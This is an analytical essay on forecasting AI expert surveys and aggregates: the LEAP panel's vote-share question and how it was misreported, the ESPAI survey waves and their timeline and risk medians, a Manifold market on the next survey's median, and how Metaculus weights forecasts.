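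People who are rewarded only for agreeing could also agree on an answer that takes no research. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same figure for how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. If all three say zero, none can gain by changing their answer alone. The others lose their reason to say zero if they know that at least one of the three always does the research, and expect that their own research would lead to the same figure. Ordinary survey respondents don't have this problem, since nobody pays them to match each other.

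### Thresholds and round numbers

Some questions ask only whether a future median will be above or below a threshold. To answer them, a forecaster needs to know both where the median will probably be and how far it might move. Suppose a yearly survey asks AI researchers when AI will be able to run a large company. Last year's median was 2040, and the question is whether the next median will be earlier than 2037.

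Three forecasters each think the median will most likely be 2040, with other possible medians spread around it in a bell curve. The first gives the curve a standard deviation (a measure of its width) of 1.5 years, so she should answer 2%. The second uses 3 years and should answer 16%, and the third uses 6 years and should answer 31%. None of these answers depends directly on when AI will actually run a company, so the first forecaster could expect that to happen in 2030 and still be right to answer 2%.

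The median moves partly because of news and partly because of who happens to reply. If researchers' individual answers form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years, and 400 of them reply at random, chance alone gives the median a standard deviation of about 1.25 years. With 100 replies, it is about 2.5 years. A forecaster who assumes that the median will move only if something happens in AI will therefore be overconfident, especially about small surveys.

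The curve also needs a centre, and last year's median isn't always the right one. A coherent forecaster can't expect her own probability to move in a known direction, but a crowd's median can drift predictably because its members have different information. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, by Allen, Morris and Shin, shows that this constraint on a single forecaster needn't hold for average expectations in a market.

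Bell curves work badly when people answer in round numbers. Suppose the same survey also asks for the probability that AI will run a large company by 2035. Out of 101 researchers, 38 say less than 10%, 30 say exactly 10%, and 33 say more. The median is the 51st answer in order, which is 10%. It would rise above 10% only if at least 18 of the people at or below that figure moved above it, so quite a few researchers could raise their estimates without changing the median.

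A forecaster might therefore give a 15% chance that next year's median will be 5%, a 55% chance that it will be 10%, a 20% chance that it will be 15%, and a 10% chance that it will be 20%. If the question asks whether the median will be above 10%, she should answer 30%. If it asks whether the median will be at least 10%, she should answer 85%. The answers differ by the 55% chance that the median will be exactly 10%. ESPAI has had such a tie, at 5%.

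She should bet against "above 10%" even though the average of her possible medians is 11.25%. Ties like this are much less likely for a median date on Metaculus, because the site gives the date to the day.

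## An expert panel asked to predict its own later vote

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a survey called LEAP since June 2025. About once a month, it sends the same panel of people five or six questions about the future of AI, and it plans to continue for at least three years. In the first survey, it asked them to predict how the panel would vote at the end of 2030 on how fast AI had progressed. titotal's examples in the previous section come from that question. When the institute published the results, it reported the predicted votes as if they were probabilities. It changed the wording three weeks later, after two outside critics objected.

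### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, including 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The institute looked for people whom a policymaker might consult, such as heavily cited researchers and staff at well-known think tanks. It also put the questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts earn about $167 per survey, and superforecasters earn half that. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and superforecasters took twice as long.

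The experts who accepted differed somewhat from those the institute had invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement about using resources to do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, and the results changed little.

Panelists receive a fee regardless of their answers and can also win prizes for accuracy. The institute scores probabilities with the Brier score and single-number estimates, such as a predicted vote share, with squared error. Both rules reward honest answers on average, though Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the best forecasters can tempt people to exaggerate. In titotal's example, either 19% or 86% of the panel would vote "rapid", and the best answer under squared error was 35%. A forecaster who cared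 only about finishing first might choose 19% or 86%, because 35% is certain to be off by at least 16 percentage points.

### The scenario question

The institute asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for the general level of AI progress at the end of 2030. Each panelist gave three percentages that added up to 100. The scenarios concern what AI is able to do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A capability counts if a system is about as reliable as a human professional was in 2025 and costs no more to run than that person's salary for the same working time. These are some of the main differences:

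| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of the jobs that take a person 8 hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Science | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Fast improvements to existing technology, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
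| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable with normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Cars | Still can't drive everywhere a person can | Can drive everywhere a person can | Can also drive off-road, and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

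In December 2030, the institute will ask the panel, "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date?" The resolution criteria describe the panel as experts in four fields, so the superforecasters and the public apparently won't vote. If LEAP has ended by then, or its membership has changed significantly, the institute will recruit a substitute panel with the same mix of fields.

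But the panel may already differ from the one the institute described to forecasters. The institute said LEAP was 40% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 15% people from industry and 10% economists. Of the 339 experts, 22% were computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 22% people from industry and 20% economists. This probably matters less than it seems to, because Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the four groups' forecasts. Dropouts could matter more by 2030. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first round and the second, but by only 4% after that.

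Panelists who stay until 2030 will vote on a question that affects their own scores. One vote in a panel of 339 changes the result by only 0.3 percentage points, so they'd gain very little by voting tactically. The institute also intends to reward honest votes, but in 2025 it had not yet chosen a method.

On average, the experts predicted 23% of the vote for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The median prediction for rapid progress was 20%, and the middle half of the experts gave answers between 10% and 30%.

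### From a vote share to a probability and back

The institute's report, released on 10 November 2025, presented the 23% as a probability. In it, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw that chance of the world in 2030 most closely matching the rapid scenario. They contrasted this with the views of AI company heads, several of whom had predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2029 or earlier.

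Within days, Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question on the Effective Altruism Forum, but at first for a different reason. Bouchard thought that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. Panelists had nothing lower to choose, and starting from such a high baseline might have pulled their answers upwards. As an example, Bouchard later pointed out that the Metaculus median for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, well after the slow scenario has robots loading dishwashers. (The Metaculus question also has many requirements that the scenario lacks, as Bouchard acknowledged.)

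One of the report's authors replied that a panelist could choose "slow" as the best match even if progress was slower than the scenario described, and added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If people disagreed in 2025 about whether a description fitted the AI of that year, they may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, even with the same evidence. Someone predicting the vote has to allow for this disagreement as well as for progress in AI.

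The author agreed that the report should have said "best matching", since 23% was the chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest of the three, not that everything in it would happen. But the author defended presenting the answers as probabilities, arguing that the question relied on intersubjective resolution.

On 20 November, Bouchard raised the vote share as a separate problem. Suppose one panelist is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will vote "slow", and another is 99% sure. Both would naturally answer 30%, so the answer doesn't show how confident either is. Bouchard tried a few times to persuade the institute, then passed the argument to titotal, who took it up with two of the report's authors, Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger.

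titotal found that the report contained three different accounts of what the experts had done:

- In the main text, they had given the probability that progress would be rapid.
- In a footnote, they had given the probability that the panel would choose "rapid progress".
- In the question itself, they had predicted the percentage of panelists who would choose it.

The executive summary had a fourth version, in which they had forecast what the "average LEAP panelist" would say.

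By 2 December, the institute had corrected the report and its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum to say that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario is the closest match. titotal published the full analysis four days later. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) used the new wording when summarising the results on his blog that month, but anyone who quoted the report in its first three weeks probably presented the 23% as a probability.

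### Which question did the experts answer?

The new wording matches the survey question, but it describes the experts' beliefs correctly only if they answered the question as written. titotal reports that at least one panelist, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted in a forum comment that he had misread it. titotal thinks others probably did too, because the text ran to three and a half pages, nearly all about the scenarios, and didn't remind panelists at the end what they were supposed to predict. The report itself had mixed up the three versions, even though the team behind it had presumably spent longer on the question than anyone.

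The institute already knew that panelists could misread its questions. In the third survey, it asked what percentage of weekly teaching time American schoolchildren would spend using AI tools. Panelists interpreted the question in opposite ways, and the institute left it out of its analysis because of "substantial misinterpretation".

Panelists' written explanations are weak evidence that they misread the scenario question. Several of the explanations that Murphy and colleagues quote are about AI, and none mentions how other panelists would vote. One expert thought progress since ChatGPT gave no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five years. Another called the rapid scenario "unhinged". The evidence is weak because Murphy and colleagues chose the quotations to illustrate disagreement, and because anyone predicting the vote would also need to think about AI.

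Nobody has measured how many panelists misread the question, and the numbers alone aren't enough to tell. Three probabilities and three vote shares each add up to 100%, so the survey form would have accepted either. If half the experts gave their own probabilities of rapid progress, averaging 15%, and the other half predicted vote shares, averaging 31%, the overall average would still be 23%. The institute could make a rough estimate by counting the written explanations that mention the panel. A better test would give each version of the question to a random part of the panel and compare the answers.

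Even if everyone read the question correctly, the probability they gave to rapid progress could be much lower than 23%. An expert who expects 80% of the panel to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid and 10% if it isn't would predict a share of 23% if she thought rapid progress was 19% likely. An expert who trusts the panel less, and expects 60% and 20% instead, would predict the same share if she thought rapid progress was only about 8% likely.

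The second and third surveys each had another question about a vote share. One asked what percentage of expert panelists would agree, at the end of 2030, that each of seven problems, such as hallucination or shallow reasoning, is a serious limitation of the best AI systems. The other asked the same about eight possible barriers to adoption, including cost and regulation. The institute compiled both lists from panelists' suggestions in earlier surveys.

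Readers seem less likely to mistake the results of these questions for the probability of an event, because there's no agreed measure of whether a limitation is "serious". The share of experts who think so is therefore an interesting result in itself. titotal also found these questions less confusing at a glance. All three vote-share questions from 2025 resolve at the end of 2030, so until then no one can check how well the panel predicts its own votes.

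### The institute's reasons for asking about votes

The institute wants to find out which of its forecasters are accurate, partly so that it can see what the best ones expect in the long run. This requires questions with answers, and a vote gives the institute a number to score forecasts against. If it had asked only for the probability of rapid progress, panelists in 2030 could have disagreed about which scenario had happened, and nobody could have scored the forecasts.

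The same survey also asked for the probability that AI's impact by 2040 would reach each of several levels on Nate Silver's "technological Richter scale", where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The institute never intended to score this question. It told panelists that the question was too subjective to resolve, asked for their true beliefs, and offered ten $200 prizes for the best explanations.

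The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average expected level on that question rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered in both 2025 and spring 2026, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Answers to an unscored question can therefore show how opinions change, but not whose opinion was right.

Karger also gave the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will say that AI progress is rapid whatever happens. Bob's own opinion reveals little, but he may still know how his colleagues think, and the institute can reward him for predicting their verdict correctly. titotal replied that a single answer can't separate what Bob believes about AI from what he believes about the panel. Karger's argument works if the aim is to learn what the experts will conclude as a group. But readers who saw "23% chance" in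 the report thought they were learning what experts believed about AI.

A commenter on titotal's post suggested another advantage, that people may be more honest about an unpopular opinion if a survey asks what others think. The institute doesn't seem to have made this argument.

The report author who replied to Bouchard also cited Witkowski and colleagues' 2017 work and the paper by Karger and colleagues on reciprocal scoring. Both depend on a group's combined judgement being better than that of most of its members. These are reasonable precedents for rewarding forecasters when nobody can observe the true answer. But reciprocal scoring can reward a forecaster for giving her own probability, whereas LEAP asked for a share of votes, so the precedent doesn't justify reporting LEAP's answers as probabilities.

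The word "intersubjective" may have added to the confusion. Murphy and colleagues use it for scoring methods that compare panelists' answers with one another, and they state that no question in the first three surveys resolves that way. They classify the scenario question under "ground truth", along with questions about employment statistics. The report's author presumably used the word in a broader sense in the reply to Bouchard, one that includes settling a question by a group's later vote.

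Finally, Karger said that the mistake had little effect on the report, which had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that this was one question out of 18 and that the other results might be fine. The mistake most affected the finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. Murphy and colleagues had other evidence for this finding. For example, the median expert predicted that the number of white-collar jobs would grow by 2% by the end of 2030, while Elon Musk had endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by then.

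That evidence remains, but it concerns employment, and companies can be slow to adopt a technology that already works. Murphy and colleagues gave no evidence other than the scenario question under the heading of general capabilities. Without it, the overall finding is still plausible, but the report has no direct comparison on the subject of the company heads' best-known predictions. The institute had cited the scenario results twice in its announcement, so many readers would have seen them without reading the rest.

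### titotal's replacement

titotal proposed splitting the question into parts:

- **A.** What is the probability that progress will be slow, moderate or rapid?
- **B.** What is the probability that each of these will be the panel's most common answer?
- **C.** If you think in 2030 that progress was rapid, what percentage of the panel will agree with you? (The same again for slow and moderate.)

Nobody would score A, which is there to find out what the experts believe. titotal would score B and C after the vote.

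Scoring B is simple, but C is harder because it depends on each panelist's own opinion in 2030. The institute would have to ask panelists which scenario they thought had happened before it knew which of their three predictions to score. A panelist could then pick the scenario that made her prediction look best, and the institute couldn't score anyone who had left the panel. The full set would also require nine numbers instead of three, in a survey that should take experts 30 to 40 minutes.

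titotal suggested dropping B or C if the set was too long, and C seems the better one to lose. With A and B side by side, readers could see how far experts expect the panel's verdict to differ from their own view, and the institute would still have something to score.

### The 2026 question about AGI

In its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute again asked panelists about their own future opinion. This time they gave the probability that more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they'd expect this to happen if it does. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as the human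 labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

This avoids the main problem with the 2025 question because an 80% chance of a majority is a probability, unlike a predicted vote share. But it is still the probability that most of the panel will say AGI has arrived, and an expert might think AGI will arrive years before they recognise it.

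In its heading for the results, however, the institute reported that most experts think AGI will arrive this century, with a median date of 2050, and didn't mention the vote. The full wording is in the text below the heading, but someone who read only the heading would again mistake a forecast about the panel for a forecast about AI.

The heading also makes AGI sound closer than the numbers do. The year 2050 applies only if a majority agrees at some point before 2100. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance of agreement by 2050 gives an overall chance of about 40% by that year. On the same basis, the chance reaches about 60% by 2065, so it would pass 50% some time in the late 2050s. (This is only approximate, since it combines the medians of two separate answers.)

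The definition of AGI is also somewhat unclear. In a footnote to the same post, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the AGI question as about the first year in which a commercial system beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That's a higher standard than beating 90% of professionals.

The 2025 question sets the vote for five years after the forecast. The 2026 question could resolve Yes at any time if a majority agrees, but it can't resolve No until 2100. By then nearly all of today's panelists will be dead or retired, and the institute has promised only three years of surveys. Using a panel's opinion helps decide what counts as AGI, but a forecaster who thinks AGI won't arrive this century still has to wait until 2100 for a score.

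The long period also gives the panel more chances to get it wrong. Suppose AGI never arrives, the panel votes every year until 2100, and each vote has an independent 0.5% chance of producing a mistaken majority. The chance of at least one mistaken majority in 74 votes would be about 31%. The true risk is likely to be lower, because most members would probably give the same answer each year, so real votes wouldn't be independent. But forecasters need to know whether a single majority is enough to resolve the question and how often the institute will hold a vote.

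Other questions in the same survey didn't need a vote. The institute asked for the longest software task, measured by the research group METR in hours of human work, that an AI model could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Panelists could compare their forecasts with a measurement almost immediately, though the question won't resolve until the end of the year.

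The institute has continued to use AI progress scenarios. In the eighth survey, it asked for timelines for a rapid-progress scenario. In the ninth, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked panelists to estimate many of the risks from AI under specific scenarios, partly to identify how much extra risk rapid progress would bring, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Panelists could answer these questions without predicting anyone's vote. But to score a forecast that assumes rapid progress, the institute would first need to decide whether progress was rapid, and people may disagree about that just as they might have in 2030.

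## Forecasts of the next survey of AI researchers

Nobody can check LEAP's predicted votes until 2030, but Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has already run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times. It's therefore possible to check how well someone could have predicted each later wave from the earlier ones. Traders on Manifold have also bet on one of the survey's results.

### Four waves

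For each survey, AI Impacts emails researchers who have published at leading AI venues and pays them to respond. The invitation doesn't mention risk, because mentioning it might make people who worry about AI more likely to reply. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

One of the main questions is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts combines the answers into a single year by which the researchers, as a group, give HLMI a 50% chance. In another question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

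| Wave | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | "Extremely bad", median | "Extremely bad", mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% | 14% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | 9% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | – | – |

AI Impacts didn't publish the December 2024 survey results until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The forecast years for HLMI come from a Hungarian news report on that survey, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which gives no figure for the "extremely bad" outcome. The means for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousand Authors*, a set of course slides about the 2023 survey.

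*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists the 2016 medians for all five outcomes: 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These add up to only 80%, even though each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%. A forecaster therefore can't work out the "extremely bad" median by predicting the other four and subtracting their sum from 100%.

The survey's questions have hardly changed, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2022. But the pool of respondents has grown. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two conferences up to 2022, and has since invited those who had published at five conferences or in one journal. This change could account for part of the 12-year drop in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

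ESPAI also asks more directly about extinction. In the general version of this question, respondents give the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Other respondents get one of two variants, one of which is limited to the next hundred years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the general version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 answers. By December 2024 the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%.

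The answers depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard University about existential risk from AI, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the general question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. This is unsurprising, since the audience had chosen to attend an event on that topic.

### One survey, several dates

The headline year for HLMI depends partly on how analysts process the answers. Some respondents are given fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and name the year by which they think HLMI will be that likely. Others are given fixed years and estimate the probability of HLMI by each one. Analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers, then combine the curves into one.

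The same survey answers can produce different 50% years for HLMI, depending on how an analyst combines them. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 30%, 40% and 95%. Averaging their curves gives 55% for 2040, which puts the 50% year before 2040, while taking the median curve gives 40% and puts it after 2040.

Tom Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (AI Impacts, 2024) examines how choices in the analysis affected the 2023 survey results. Earlier summary charts showed a random selection of individual answers. Adamczewski instead shaded the area covering the middle half of respondents, which shows more clearly how much the researchers disagree. He also combined the HLMI answers with answers to a separate question about when machines will be able to do every occupation.

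Combining the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and automating every occupation could change the date by decades. In the December 2024 wave, the 50% year was 2042 for HLMI but 2098 for automating every occupation. The gap is strange, since machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. According to Portfolio, the survey team isn't sure why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may explain some of it.

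The gap isn't new, either. In 2016 the median respondent expected a 50% chance of "full automation of labor" after 100 years, while the HLMI date was 45 years away. (The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a median answer and the second comes from combined curves.)

"ESPAI's date for human-level AI" could mean 2042, 2098 or something in between. This 56-year gap is almost three times the whole change in the HLMI date since 2016. A forecaster who predicted the researchers' views perfectly could still score badly by having the wrong survey question in mind.

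The same figure can vary slightly between publications. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) puts the 2023 date 13 years earlier than the 2022 date, which implies 2060 for 2022 rather than Portfolio's 2059. This difference would rarely matter, but it would have changed the answer to a question about whether the date would move by more than 12 years.

An early forecasting question about a repeat of the survey had a bigger problem with its statistic. It asked what ten groups, including AI experts, economists, superforecasters, historians and neuroscientists, would say about HLMI if somebody repeated the 2016 question in August 2025. Forecasters had to predict the unweighted average of each group's 50% years, which a few very late dates could pull far beyond the year that AI Impacts publishes. AI Impacts also ran no wave in August 2025. Its nearest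 one, eight months earlier, covered only AI researchers, so even a generous resolver could have used it for only one of the ten groups.

### A market on the 5% median

The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was exactly 5% in each of the first three waves. In Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), traders bet on whether the median would be higher in the next ESPAI. The market resolves No if it is 5% again.

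The market's creator, DismalScientist, copied the survey question into the text, so traders know which item and which statistic count. The word "next" was a problem, because DismalScientist had apparently missed a survey that AI Impacts had already run in October 2023. The preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had appeared on 5 January 2024, but the text mentions the surveys of 2016 and 2022 and suggests that the next one might not come until 2028.

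If "next" meant the first survey after 2022, the answer was already No, because the 2023 median was 5%. If it meant the first survey after the market opened, traders had to wait for the December 2024 wave. The title mentions only the "next survey of AI experts", which could also describe a different survey of about 4,250 AI researchers that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025. The text below the title rules that survey out by naming ESPAI.

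Nearly all the comments came from accounts that Manifold marks as bots. These accounts bet on No when the market was at 80% and again at 56%. One argued that the 2023 survey was probably the one that counted, and that even if DismalScientist chose the 2024 wave, the chance of Yes was only about 55%.

On 24 March 2026, about a week before the market was due to close, a bot offered to buy more No shares at 60%, saying the "next survey" was almost certainly the 2023 one. In another comment, a bot called Terminator2 asked DismalScientist which survey counted. DismalScientist replied that it was the 2024 wave, because the market dated from 2024, and promised to extend the deadline.

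This decision was reasonable. A market that opened after the 2023 results came out would have been pointless if those results settled it, and nobody who traded on the future survey would have expected them to. But the text also supported the bots' reading, and Manifold's rules left the choice to the creator.

Before the decision, the price had to reflect both the chance that the 2024 wave would count and the chance that its median would exceed 5%. On 8 March, the price on Manifold was 63%. A trader who gave the 2024 wave a 75% chance of counting would have thought that price fair only if she also gave its median an 84% chance of exceeding 5%, since 0.75 × 0.84 = 0.63.

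By 9 May the price was 69%, and the choice of survey was no longer in doubt. If traders' expectations about the 2024 median hadn't changed since March, they had given that wave about a 91% chance of counting in March (0.63 ÷ 0.69), and the ambiguity had lowered the price by only six percentage points. But the market had 49 traders and a volume of a few thousand mana, so one person's bet could have moved the price that far.

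After the decision, each bot's expected profit depended on the price at which it had bought. With the chance of Yes estimated at 55%, a No share was now worth 0.45 mana. A bot that had bought No when the market was at 80% had paid 0.20 mana per share, so it could still expect a profit of 0.25 mana. One that had bought at 56% had paid 0.44 mana, so it could expect a profit of only 0.01 mana.

### Why the median might stay at 5%

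The bots' best argument was that 5% is a round number that researchers may write when they mean that a risk is small but not negligible. One bot called it a "Schelling point", an answer that people converge on without consulting each other. If enough researchers answer this way, the median can stay at 5% while many individual answers change.

The 2023 survey provides some support for this. On the extinction-or-disempowerment question, the median was 5% even among researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who have barely thought about a subject probably don't have a precise probability in mind. But the result could also mean that thinking about the subject doesn't change researchers' answers much.

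*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These figures give an idea of how far the answers were from a higher median. The question with 51% must have been the one whose median was 10%. If the "extremely bad" question was the one with 38%, up to 12 in every 100 respondents would have had to raise their answers above 5% for its median to move. That's a big change for 14 months, though not an impossible one.

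The bots also pointed out that the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. This is weaker evidence, because the mean could have fallen if a few very worried people became less worried, or if the larger 2023 survey included a smaller share of them. A trader could infer little from either about people near the median.

Some of the bots reasoned as if the researchers hadn't yet answered the survey. The researchers had answered in December 2024, so nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 could affect the results. One bot wrote that a higher median would require a near-miss or a dramatic jump in AI capabilities, and that neither had happened. Another complained that the price seemed to be based on a survey result that "doesn't exist", though the result did exist and AI Impacts hadn't published it.

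Traders were therefore predicting a number that was already fixed and that a few people presumably knew. AI news from after December 2024 didn't help them. The best evidence was anything that showed what researchers had thought around that time, such as their answers to other surveys.

### Twenty-one months of waiting

AI Impacts took 21 months to publish the results of its December 2024 wave, compared with less than three months for the 2023 results. A forecaster who assumed the 2023 delay would have predicted publication by March 2025.

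In July 2025, AlexChalk asked in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* for more recent evidence that researchers gave extremely bad outcomes about a 5% chance. AlexChalk already knew of *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022), but it used a separate survey from 2019. Grace replied two days later that the 2024 results should be out soon. In October 2025, she again described them as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' answers to common questions about its methods.

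If the market had kept its deadline of 1 April 2026, DismalScientist would have had to either resolve it No without a result or ask a moderator to cancel it.

### What the September results suggest

The market, which was still open in May, resolves on the median for "extremely bad" outcomes, but the press reports of September 2026 covered the question about extinction or disempowerment. SMARTmania's Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers to that question. Neither it nor Portfolio reports the median needed to resolve the market.

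A hurried trader could easily see "median 10%" in the news and conclude that Yes had won. One of the bots had foreseen a similar mistake and, after DismalScientist settled which wave counted, asked for confirmation that the market would follow the question quoted in its description, because ESPAI's other questions about extinction could have a different median.

The new 10% is still evidence for Yes, since both questions concern similar outcomes and the same researchers answered them. But the change in opinion was probably smaller than a doubling of the median suggests, because the mean on the general version rose by only about two percentage points.

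According to Portfolio, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10% when AI Impacts pooled all three versions of the question. If about 15 of the 1,489 people had answered 5% instead of 10%, the pooled median would have been below 10%, so a slightly different sample could have led to a very different headline.

The median for the "extremely bad" question may also have been harder to raise. In 2023 the mean answer to that question was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction-or-disempowerment question, though both had a median of 5%. On the "extremely bad" question, respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which might discourage them from giving a large share to the worst one. It is quite possible for one median to reach 10% while the other stays at 5%.

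Researchers can look much less worried about existential risk when a survey asks an open question about their concerns instead of asking for a probability. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with ESPAI, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation. But a forecaster who confused the two kinds of question would badly misjudge the results of either.

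### Two simple rules

Before studying AI news or researchers' moods, a forecaster could try a rule that needs only the earlier survey results. One rule is to predict the same HLMI date as in the last survey. Another is to assume the date will keep moving at the same yearly rate as between the last two surveys.

| Wave | Same as last time | Continue the trend | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2061 (2 years too late) | – | 2059 |
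| 2023 | 2059 (12 years too late) | 2059 (12 years too late) | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2047 (5 years too late) | 2035 (7 years too early) | 2042 |

The trend rule can't predict 2022 because it needs two earlier waves. For 2023, it barely changes the forecast, because the date had moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022. For the wave after that, it projects another sudden 12-year drop and overshoots. Over the two waves that both rules can predict, the average error is 8.5 years for "same as last time" and 9.3 years for the trend.

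A longer trend would have worked better in 2024. The date moved two years earlier per calendar year between 2016 and 2023, and continuing at that rate gives 2045, only three years too late. But it's easy to pick the best trend after seeing the answer, and this one would have missed the 2023 drop just as badly.

Forecasting that HLMI will stay the same number of years away has done worse in every wave than forecasting the same calendar year as the previous survey. The surveys put the HLMI date 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, so a forecaster who expected the distance to stay the same would have been 8, 13 and 6 years too late.

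For the "extremely bad" median, both rules give 5% for 2023, which was correct, and "same as last time" was also correct in 2022. On the general extinction-or-disempowerment question in 2024, "same as last time" gives a median of 5%, but the actual median was 10%. Its error for the mean was only 2.1 percentage points. A median of round numbers can be perfectly predictable for years and then jump, so a good record of predicting it doesn't justify much confidence about the next survey.

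Two or three waves are far too few to show which rule is better, but every time "same as last time" missed, the HLMI date had moved earlier. A forecaster might reasonably start from the last result and shift her prediction a few years earlier, with a wide range around it. AI Impacts sees little reason to think that the researchers' forecasts are highly reliable, but the forecaster only has to predict what they will say.

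If AI Impacts ran another wave in December 2026, assuming no change from the last wave would give a forecast of 2042. Extending the change since 2016 would give about 2037, and extending the change between the last two waves would give 2032. The new respondents would have seen two more years of AI progress than those who gave the date of 2042, which is a reason to favour the earlier end of that range.

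## Questions on where the Metaculus AGI date will stand

AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its last survey, but anyone can look up the current medians of Metaculus's two AGI questions. A question such as "Will the general AI median be earlier than 2030 on this day next year?" should therefore have an answer within minutes of the deadline. Knowing how Metaculus calculates the median helps in forecasting it, because the formula gives some forecasters far more influence than others.

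### How Metaculus calculates the median

Metaculus describes the community prediction as a consensus of recent forecasts. It calculates it in four steps:

1. Keep only the latest forecast from each person.
2. Number these forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1.
3. Give forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n, which grows quickly with n.
4. Combine the weighted forecasts. On a date question, each person has spread probability over many dates, so Metaculus merges these into one distribution. The median is the date by which the merged distribution reaches 50%.

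As a rule of thumb, if a question has N forecasters, about √N of them need to forecast or update before the community prediction changes substantially. The weak AGI question has about 1,800 forecasters, so about 42 would need to do so.

So few forecasts are enough because the newest ones carry much of the weight. Among 1,800 forecasts, the newest 42 have about 40% of the total weight and the newest 57 have half, while the oldest 900 together have about three millionths. Forecasts entered in 2021 and never updated therefore have almost no effect today, and they can't explain much of the probability that remains on past dates in the weak AGI question.

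A forecast loses weight only when other people forecast after it, no matter how old it is. By default, Metaculus automatically withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime, but the AGI questions are due to stay open for about 180 years. With that setting, a forecast made in 2020 would stand until 2038.

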